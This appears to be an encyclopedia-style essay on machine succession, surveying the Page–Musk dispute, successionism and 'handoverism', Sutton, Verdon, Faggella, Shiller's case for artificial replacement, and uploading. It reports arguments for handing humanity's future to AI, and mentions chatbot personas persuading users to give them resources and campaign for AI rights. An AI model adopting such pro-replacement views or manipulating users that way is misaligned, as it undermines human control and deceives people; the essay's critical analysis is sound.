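# Machine Succession: Would Posthuman Futures Preserve Human Values, Continuity and Unity?

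## What machine succession means and where the idea came from

Machine succession is the passing of power over the future from biological humans to other minds, whether or not humans survive it. Those minds might be artificial intelligences built from scratch, or people who have moved their minds into machines. Writers have argued about it since the nineteenth century, mostly as a question for philosophy and evolutionary theory. More recently it has divided the people who build AI. Some of them dread a succession, some expect to live comfortably through one, and a few, called successionists, think people should welcome machine successors even if humanity ends.

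The best-known quarrel on the subject was between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Business Insider, in *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023), placed it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Page reportedly said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and he called Musk a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life forms. The term, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics and means someone who favours their own species merely because it is theirs. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013. In Isaacson's version, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk warned that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans entirely.

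Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded and later left. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He also told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page insulted him (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

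Musk was defending the survival of humans, and he did not think they had to be the most intelligent minds to deserve it. Page, according to others, argued that digital minds are also a form of life and that a future with them in charge can go well. The remark about extinction should carry less weight than the rest because it comes from Musk, who had an interest in it, as his lawsuit depended on the purpose for which he and others founded OpenAI. The accounts also attribute two different positions to Page. People of a sort would survive if humans merged with machines, but not if AI wiped humans out.

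### Replacement, transformation and coexistence

Replacement is succession by machines built from scratch, after which biological humans die out. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gave the simple example of swapping every human for a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024.

Transformation is succession by beings who develop from particular humans through enhancement, merging with machines or uploading. An upload is a working copy of a person's mind, run on a computer. A surgeon might get memory implants at fifty, have her brain scanned at ninety, and continue practicing for centuries as an upload.

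Under coexistence, biological humans live beside more capable minds. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports Musk as saying that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives (an AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task). A more dignified version is handover, which Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes as a future in which humanity survives in comfort but entrusts its direction to an AI. Her leading example is the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's too.

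Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, distinguished replacement from transformation in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026). According to Torres, successionists want autonomous machines that displace humans much as an invasive species displaces the natives of an island, while a larger group in Silicon Valley wants posthumans who are "extensions of us". A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, whether it began as a human or as a machine.

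Torres criticizes both camps and regards their dispute as an internal disagreement among people whose plans would end the species. Torres's phrase "replacement view" is broader than replacement in the sense just given, because it also covers uploads who let the biological species die out. Torres also does not expect coexistence to last, arguing that once posthumans run the world, they will have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who will serve no purpose and will use up resources that posthumans could put to what they consider better uses. That conclusion needs a premise about what posthumans care about. People spend a good deal on elderly relatives and old forests that earn them nothing, and posthumans might or might not do the same. Torres's argument is strong against anyone who simply assumes that they would.

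Individual thinkers do not stay in one camp. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with it successfully (quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Altman preferred the merge. Musk told the jury that his brain-implant company Neuralink was working towards "AI-human symbiosis", which is a form of transformation, while his Labrador comparison describes coexistence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success "for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected reactions from readers who took this as an endorsement of replacement, and Teslo thinks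 Musk has accepted the idea he once fought. Musk did not say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards.

Humans can also lose control without any succession. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI could disrupt the systems people depend on so badly that nobody has control, whereas succession requires some other mind to have it. Chin and colleagues also point out that control comes at different levels, and that a group can lose it over lesser matters while keeping it over greater ones. A handover would do the reverse, because people would still run their own households and friendships while an AI decided the direction of their civilisation.

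### Values, continuity and unity

A succession could cost three things, and a given future may keep some of them and lose others.

The first is shared values, meaning whether the successors care about the things that humans think make a future worth having, such as love, knowledge, fairness or beauty. Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) compares two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human ancestors fondly, and make art as hard for people today to follow as *Ulysses* would be for a caveman. In the other, a machine with no inner experience turns the galaxy into paperclips. Humans have lost power in both stories, but Alexander could regard the first as basically fine.

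Continuity concerns the link between the successors and people who have already lived. The usual measure is connectedness, the degree to which a later being carries on the memories, character and aims of an earlier one. A machine might love everything its makers loved and still not be any of them.

Unity means that humankind remains one community, whose members recognise each other as belonging to it and can live under common terms. Humanity has never been politically united, but all living people share a biology and roughly the same range of abilities, and no group is so far ahead that the others cannot understand or bargain with it.

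Suppose one rich country uploads all its citizens and no other country does. The uploads remember their childhoods, keep their constitution and support the same football clubs, so values and continuity survive. But unity is lost, because the uploads don't age and think many times faster than everyone else, and the people of other countries have become something like a protected population. Alternatively, machines trained on the whole of human writing might share human values and treat every person alike, but continuity would be lost because none of them was ever a human. Readers who object to only one of these outcomes can tell whether unity or continuity matters more to them.

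### Forecast, verdict and proposal

People who discuss succession often fail to separate three claims: that it will happen, that it would be good, and that we should bring it about. The first is a forecast and needs evidence about technology and competition. The second is a moral judgement, which could be true even if succession never happens. The third is a proposal to act, and it needs more support than either of the others. Someone who thinks good successors are possible may still think the ones now being built would be bad. Alexander held roughly this view in 2024. He could accept some successors, but he did not expect AIs of that kind to appear by default. If succession is certain, campaigning for it can change only when it happens or what kind of successor arrives, so campaigners have to argue about those.

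Published accounts of machine succession often mix prediction with approval. *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) defines "handoverism" as the idea that humanity "will, or should," hand control of its future to AI. Mills likewise describes a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. But a person can expect this outcome without wanting it. A man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent rule by an AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that only some of those who expect it think it would be good.

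### From Butler to "successionism"

The idea is much older than modern computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and that humans would become something like their domestic animals. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that people would replace their bodies with mechanical ones piece by piece. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and outlined how a human mind might be transferred into one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth as our children.

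The word "successionism" came into wider use much later. It was current by October 2025, when Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, published *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, about how the belief spreads, on LessWrong. He argued that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that this discomfort makes people receptive to ideologies that recast the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This explanation of why people might find the belief attractive would apply equally if the belief were true. The term reached general readers during 2026. Torres cites articles by the statistician Olle Häggström and by Sigal Samuel of Vox, and Samuel discussed the subject on the Vox podcast The Gray Area, whose makers called successionism a growing movement. In October, Torres complained that the label gives readers the impression that replacement is the only plan that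 would end the biological species.

It is uncertain how many people hold the view. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo's impression from conversations was that successionism was uncommon there but the wish for a handover was alarmingly common. Her essay helped bring the word "handoverism" into use in November 2026, and within two weeks it was part of a dispute between companies. Mills reported that rival executives were objecting to a view they associated with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

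Amodei rejected the report the same day. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Zvi Mowshowitz printed the reply in full in *Being Against Handoverism*. In the reply, Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, which he would refuse even if it produced better decisions, and distinguishes it from letting AI drive a car or design a drug. Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills relied largely on unnamed sources for what employees think, so her report is better evidence that the view exists inside Anthropic than that its leadership holds it. Amodei's distinction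 between tasks and government is clear enough in principle, but it is harder to say how it would hold up if very many tasks were delegated at once.

### How far AI has come

No AI system yet holds the power that succession would involve, but AI now does a substantial part of the work of building its successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (covered in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own measure and its own models to make the ratings, and the figure refers to work done under human supervision.

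An outside review followed in November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to using AI in research, as Diario Popular reported in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR heavily qualified these numbers, noting that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, and that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that AI could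 not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

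## The case for welcoming machine successors

People who would welcome machine successors, even if it meant the end of humanity, do so for different reasons, and rejecting one does not answer the others. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the physicist Guillaume Verdon appeal to the history and physics of the universe. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, appeals to how great a successor could be, and the philosopher Derek Shiller to how well the inhabitants of the future could live.

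### The next stage of the universe

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that power will inevitably pass to AI or to augmented humans, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. He said that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that finding out how intelligence works would be a triumph for that effort.

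Sutton admits that this reason is centred on humans. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe, and counts four great stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities.

The step from life to design matters most to Sutton. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding what they copy. Two parents can have an intelligent child while knowing nothing about how intelligence works. In his view, the makers of a designed mind do understand it, so they can change it on purpose and at a different speed. In time AIs will design other AIs, and perhaps no mind will be produced by replication any more. He thinks we should be proud of starting this.

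Sutton's own views about AI blur the contrast. In his well-known 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that AI methods that learn for themselves with a lot of computing power keep outperforming methods with human knowledge built in. The designers of a mind that learns from experience understand its learning rule, but they may have little idea what it has learned. Sutton also expects digital minds to copy themselves. An AI with spare computing power might send a copy to study Indonesia and then merge the results back in, but he warns that the returning copy could carry viruses or hidden goals that take over the original. Minds that make copies they cannot fully inspect seem much like replicators.

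Even if the four stages are right, it doesn't follow that the fourth is good. Later stages can be worse than earlier ones, as with a tumour. If later were always better, the best stage would be the last, which on present physics is probably a cold, dark universe where nothing happens. Most people think life was an improvement on bare rock because living creatures can enjoy things and care about things. By that standard, some designed minds would be an improvement and others a disaster. Appealing to "the point of view of the universe" gives no reason to favour newcomers either. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase to mean that one individual's good counts for no more than another's, which protects the interests of existing humans as much as anyone's.

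Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel asked why people should then feel positive about it. Even if we count the successors as part of humanity, he said, the Nazis were human too, and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or atom bombs, and that how open people are to change depends on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel replied that Russians fed up with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change they would get. Patel's argument is stronger, because people without power still have reason to care who rules them, and a bad situation can get worse.

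Sutton is more persuasive when he argues for modesty. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict. He would rather people worked towards their own local goals, and he wants any change to be voluntary. This is a fair warning to anyone planning the distant future. But it applies at least as strongly to people who build superintelligence, since they would be choosing a future for everybody. And if succession will happen whatever people want, it doesn't meet his condition that change be voluntary.

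A journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he began his answer by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Many of his opponents could agree with that, because they want to protect people and have no special attachment to DNA.

Verdon bases his argument on physics. Under the name Beff Jezos, he helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit quotes a central passage from the movement's founding notes. It begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially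 favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. E/acc aims to acknowledge this tendency and speed it up. Verdon does not discuss human extinction in the passage, but he does not distinguish between biological matter and silicon either, so his principle would favour machines if they captured more energy than people.

The word "exponentially" comes from a genuine result in statistical physics. In its simplest form, it compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

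P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released by the process, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that releases heat equal to 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, which helps explain why ash does not turn back into wood. But the formula does not rank one possible future against another. A process that would release plenty of heat may still not happen, which is why sugar can sit in a bowl for years without burning. England's hypothesis goes well beyond this formula, and extending it from driven matter in a laboratory to the fate of a civilisation is another large step.

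Even if the universe does have this tendency, that gives us no reason to help it along. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy faster than the living forest did, but that is no reason to let it burn. And if the universe favoured such futures as heavily as Verdon thinks, they would hardly need a movement to bring them about.

Both arguments need a premise about value. One could say that understanding is good in itself and that designed minds could understand far more than we do. Their arrival would then be good for a reason that many humans already accept. But being the next stage would no longer be enough to make succession good. The successors would actually have to have the valuable quality, and somebody would have to find out whether they had it.

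### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella does set such a condition. He thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to build a mind so capable and wise that you would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. He calls such a mind a worthy successor. The definition appears in Wired's report on the symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Faggella sees humanity as one carrier of consciousness, which others might carry further. He is blunter in posts that Kulveit quotes, where he dismisses a future of "dumb apes forever" and writes of a kind of being that stands above man "as man is above rodents".

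AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended the San Francisco event, held in a $30 million mansion. Faggella had told Wired's reporter that it was about "posthuman transition", not artificial general intelligence that would forever serve humanity as a tool. That September he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. In the emailed version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella told Carson that he was brave to come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

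Successionists, according to a Vox passage that Torres quotes, believe that AIs could become our moral superiors and infer that it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. But an AI that might one day become wiser than us has no claim to authority until it does, and it might never do so without the kind of work on its values that successionists object to.

Faggella's definition is more demanding. It concerns who determines the future, so humans could live on under a worthy successor. It also excludes any AI that falls short, so someone could accept the definition and still want to stop a company from building an unworthy one.

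It is less clear who "you" are. If everyone alive had to prefer the successor, probably none would ever qualify, but if only its builders had to, a few people would be deciding for the whole species. We would also be poor judges, because by Faggella's own comparison we would be like rodents judging humans, and a rodent cannot tell a wise human from a foolish one. Kulveit warns that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made any progress in moral philosophy. A much more capable system might win our glad preference without deserving it. Faggella therefore needs a way to check worthiness that does not depend on how the candidate makes us feel.

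### Shiller's argument from future well-being

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, needs neither a theory of the cosmos nor any admiration for power. His paper appeared in the journal Bioethics in 2017. He assumes that a good life matters wherever it occurs, and asks who should live in the future if we could choose. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. We will have the power to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
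2. It will be comparatively easy to keep human vices and defects out of them.
3. When we can make future generations much better off at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, materials and effort that sustain humans could sustain better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
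5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

He concludes that once we can design creatures who would live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

The first assumption covers consciousness, emotion, creativity, relationships and free will, in whatever sense humans have it. Shiller admits that consciousness is the most controversial item and that he cannot properly defend it in the paper, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. If neurons control what we do and artificial parts can do the work of neurons, then we could build creatures that behave as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think they also experience things as we do. The second assumption rests on evolution, which favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits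 made anyone happy. As a result, we age, feel pain, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly. A designer starting afresh would not need to include any of these traits.

Shiller devotes most of his philosophical argument to the Future Beneficence Principle, which is hard to defend because our choices affect which people come to exist. A climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it produces a different population. People born on an overheated planet could not complain that a better policy would have improved their lives, because under that policy they would never have been born. Yet most of us think it wrong to overheat the planet for our own gain. Shiller turns this judgment into the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being if doing so would harm future generations far more than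 we benefit, even if it also changes who they are. He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle must also accept the duty to benefit future generations.

To resist Shiller's argument, a critic must distinguish harming the future from failing to help it. The critic might say that harming is something we do, while failing to help only allows a worse outcome. Shiller finds that distinction suspect because he thinks it gets its appeal from the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. The critic could instead say that it is worse to lower someone's well-being than to fail to raise it. But if each course of action brings different people into existence, no future individual's well-being goes up or down. We only choose between a group that lives better and a group that lives worse, so a rule against picking the worse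 group is also a rule in favour of picking the better one.

He has another argument for treating benefits like harms. Nearly every large policy will do some good and some harm in the far future. If only the harms counted, we would have to give up policies that are good on the whole.

This last argument shows that benefits can outweigh harms, but Shiller needs to show that we have a duty to provide those benefits. A surgeon may cut a patient to cure them without owing an operation to everyone who would benefit from one. The argument about identity is harder to answer. The best reply may be one he considers in a footnote, that we must not make the future worse than it would be on its present course but have no duty to make it better. Shiller doubts that the future has such a course when so much depends on what we choose. In the case of replacement, though, it seems to have a fairly obvious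 one, which is that people go on having children.

Shiller compares his view with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. If an artificial child would live better than a biological one, the same reasoning favours the artificial child. Shiller prefers his own principle because it also counts every later generation, so the advantages of a lasting utopia accumulate. He finds a stronger thesis about as plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. He points out that wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives.

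Without the premise that resources are finite, Shiller could conclude only that we should create happy machines as well as people. He is writing about one planet, much of which humans have turned into farmland. A civilisation with the energy of many stars could leave the Earth to its inhabitants by giving up a tiny fraction of its resources. Someone who wanted to maximise total happiness would still take the Earth. Shiller's milder principle calls for great improvements that require little sacrifice, and the more resources the successors have, the less they would gain from our share.

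Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He leaves open whether it is an obligation. We might do nothing wrong by carrying on, and a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have natural children. He does not justify imposing replacement on living people against their wishes, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. Humanity would end by having artificial children in place of natural ones, or by dwindling as each generation became much smaller than the last. The final humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny.

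These limits make the proposal much less frightening but also very hard to carry out. Kulveit objects that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to use force or trickery. Shiller relies on neither, but this means humanity continues for as long as a modest number of people keep having families. The sacrifice is also probably not small for people who badly want grandchildren, or who care about what becomes of their language or religion. Shiller replies in effect that our attachment to our own species has no weighty justification. But giving up even an unjustified attachment can be painful, and his calculation should include that pain.

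Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection is good for us, because a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He agrees that a meaningful life may need obstacles, but argues that humans would be remarkably lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that we don't teach children to manage money badly so that solvency will mean more to them later. If death or failure in love does improve a life, designers could include it in the best proportion. He grants that overcoming a self-imposed limit may add less to a life than overcoming an external one, but a limit that designers build into a creature is external to that creature.

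Another objection is that we could perfect humans through medicine and genetics instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed to be repaired. Human traits arise from complex interactions between genes and environment, and fixing one problem may create a larger one elsewhere. Even perfected humans would need food and space, while artificial creatures might need far less of both. This last argument is stronger against improved medicine than against uploading, because uploads wouldn't need farmland either.

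The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, and that we should preserve ourselves as we preserve gorillas and blue whales. Shiller grants that a world full of identical happy machines would have lost something. But he says that humans are all rather alike, and that the same resources could support far more varied artificial communities. Humanity has also been terrible for natural diversity, and an efficient artificial population could return much of the Earth to the wild. He doubts that it is fair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more varied. If the species has value as a species, a token number of people in small communities would preserve that value. This would keep some humans on something like a reservation rather than let the species go extinct, although Shiller considers it within the spirit of his proposal.

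Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the paper as a reductio, an argument whose conclusion is so unacceptable that one of its premises must be false. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, a view he calls extreme. They could hold that something in us is irreplaceable, though he can think of no good candidate and considers the obvious one, naturalness, ad hoc. Or they could say that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know whether we had made one. Shiller calls this "a very reasonable stance", especially in the second form, but complains that it does not answer the moral question. That is a fair philosophical complaint, but the doubt would still be reason enough not to go ahead. If the successors turned out to feel nothing, we would have exchanged all human well-being for none, and nobody would be left to undo it.

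### Musk and the biological bootloader

Shiller is at least explicit about the last humans, whereas Elon Musk was not in his October 2026 post. It described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". In August 2014 Musk had tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader", as Ginevra Davis recalls in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. In April 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that we are one, in a post that the Bulgarian newspaper Trud printed in *Мъск*. The October 2026 post was the first of the three to treat the role as a potential success.

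Some readers took Musk's post as an endorsement of replacement. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was "finally clear" (Torres reproduces both). Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) connected the post with Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan in Texas. Terafab's website expresses the hope that "we" will become a galactic civilisation and harness all the energy in a galaxy, and Mother Jones asked who "we" were. Musk's AI company, xAI, did not immediately reply when asked whether successionism was company policy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*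 (2026) was milder, reporting that he had reframed an old warning but still highlighted the risks of AI.

Taken literally, Musk stated only what would count as success for a bootloader, and his later remarks suggest that he does not want AI to replace humans. That same month he told Walter Isaacson that he could hardly imagine humans in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped the AI would be nice to us. He suggested it might be a friendly assistant or a gardener, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reported that he said on a podcast on 1 December that he wanted both humanity and AI to develop.

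Those remarks make it unlikely that Musk wants humans gone, but they do not settle whether he would count a future without humans as a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded in February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk no longer seemed so concerned about human survival and would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also considers Musk an unreliable narrator, so no single statement of his, alarming or reassuring, should carry much weight. The most likely reading is that Musk hopes for coexistence, does not expect humans to be in charge, and would find some consolation in the machines if coexistence failed.

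### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people come to like the idea of succession, whether or not it is true. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce the mismatch between its models and what it observes. Conflicting beliefs produce a similar tension, known as cognitive dissonance, and an idea can spread just because it relieves that tension.

People who build AI are under a lot of psychological strain. Most know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they are speeding it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass human achievements, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side. They have also grown up with good reasons to associate technology with progress. Successionism relieves the strain by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and expect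 a good future. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AGI development. He also thinks chatbots may now help spread such ideas, because personas that claim to be conscious can win users' protection and attention.

The theory is hard to test. Kulveit says that builders have other ways of feeling better, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is best for the good guys to get there first, and that successionism is a less common choice. That fits Teslo's impression that successionism is rare in San Francisco, but almost any level of support would fit unless someone says in advance how much the theory predicts.

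Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he saves his arguments against them for an appendix. There he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then acting as if they had established the much bolder claim that the successors we are likely to get by default will be good. The charge would be unfair to Shiller, who states his conditions openly, but it does apply to anyone who cites Shiller's paper in support of the AI that companies are building now.

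A commenter on the post thought it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and said that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about belief in AI doom and had made notes on it. People who expect doom can also see themselves as heroes, and have the satisfaction of knowing something momentous that everyone else ignores. Explaining where a belief came from can reduce its value as testimony. If AI developers would tend to approve of succession whether or not it was a good idea, then the fact that some of them approve is poor evidence that it is. But such an explanation cannot show that Shiller's premises are false, or that the danger doomsayers foresee is imaginary.

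## The case for becoming the successors ourselves

Some people think humans should become the more capable minds themselves, by changing into posthumans, rather than be replaced by machines or retire comfortably under them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a personal reason for wanting this. He was happy for machines to inherit the Earth, as long as he could join them. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he called becoming posthuman a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake us in everything and exclude us from whatever is interesting.

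### From better bodies to copied minds

The mildest way to become our own successors is to keep the human body and improve it. Dario Amodei, in an essay that Torres quotes, thinks a century of medical progress compressed into a few years could greatly lengthen human life, and might let people raise their intelligence or radically modify their biology. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, thought biology would never be enough. Protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components in the 1980s could already switch billions of times. He concluded that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". That matters only if the goal is to keep up with robots and not, for example, to be healthy at 150.

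Implants leave the brain in place and add to it. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* mentions electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and cochlear implants that restore hearing, but neither makes anyone more capable than a healthy person. Moravec imagined a much more ambitious device. Surgeons have treated some epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, with surprisingly little effect on daily life. Moravec suggested wiring the cut ends to a computer, which at first would only pass messages between the halves but would learn from them and begin to add its own. As the brain failed with age, the computer would take over its functions until the whole mind was in the machine.

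A more drastic route replaces the brain's neurons a few at a time. Moravec described such an operation in *Mind Children* (1988), and it became the model for later accounts. The patient lies awake with only the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind but not yet programmed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and detecting the pulses between neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and gives it the same inputs as the living tissue. Surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.

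The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the living layer and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the useless tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and a train of thought that began in the brain continues in the computer. The surgeon lifts out the hand and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new body of the style and colour he or she chose.

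The button might not protect the patient from losing awareness. In a 1990 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose pointed out that a person might well not notice when a small part of the cortex stopped working. As the surgeon removed more tissue, less of the person would remain to notice anything, and awareness could fade without a complaint. A program that copied the tissue's signals exactly would also make the patient report that all was well, whether or not it was. Penrose had separate reasons for doubting that computation could produce awareness, and his objection does not show that awareness would fade, but even a flawless operation would not show whether the patient was still aware.

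The most drastic route is to scan the whole brain at once and start a copy elsewhere. Moravec also described this option, and acknowledged that some people would call the result a new person. Once a mind is a program, by either method, it can think a thousand times faster, travel between planets by laser and keep backups in case of accidents.

Moravec also proposed a wearable computer that would watch its owner for decades, learn to imitate them and take over when they died. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. The model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation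 would recall the memory or find it missing. This distinction counts against Moravec's proposal, because the computer could imitate its owner well enough to fool friends on the phone and still lack most of the owner's memories.

### Bostrom's case for posthuman life

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) argues that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from growing into one of them. In his account, someone can become posthuman through any one of three capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition, or emotion, which includes enjoying life and responding well to other people. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society.

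Bostrom starts from what people already want. We fit air bags, pay for schools and try to control our tempers. People who already have a lot of some capacity, such as gifted musicians, often seem keener than others to have more of it. Most healthy 90-year-olds would probably take another good year. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth dieting, exercising and giving up alcohol to reach that age. Bostrom concludes that people's offhand answers are a poor guide to what they value. He thinks it implausible that improvements would stop being valuable exactly at the limits of present human ability.

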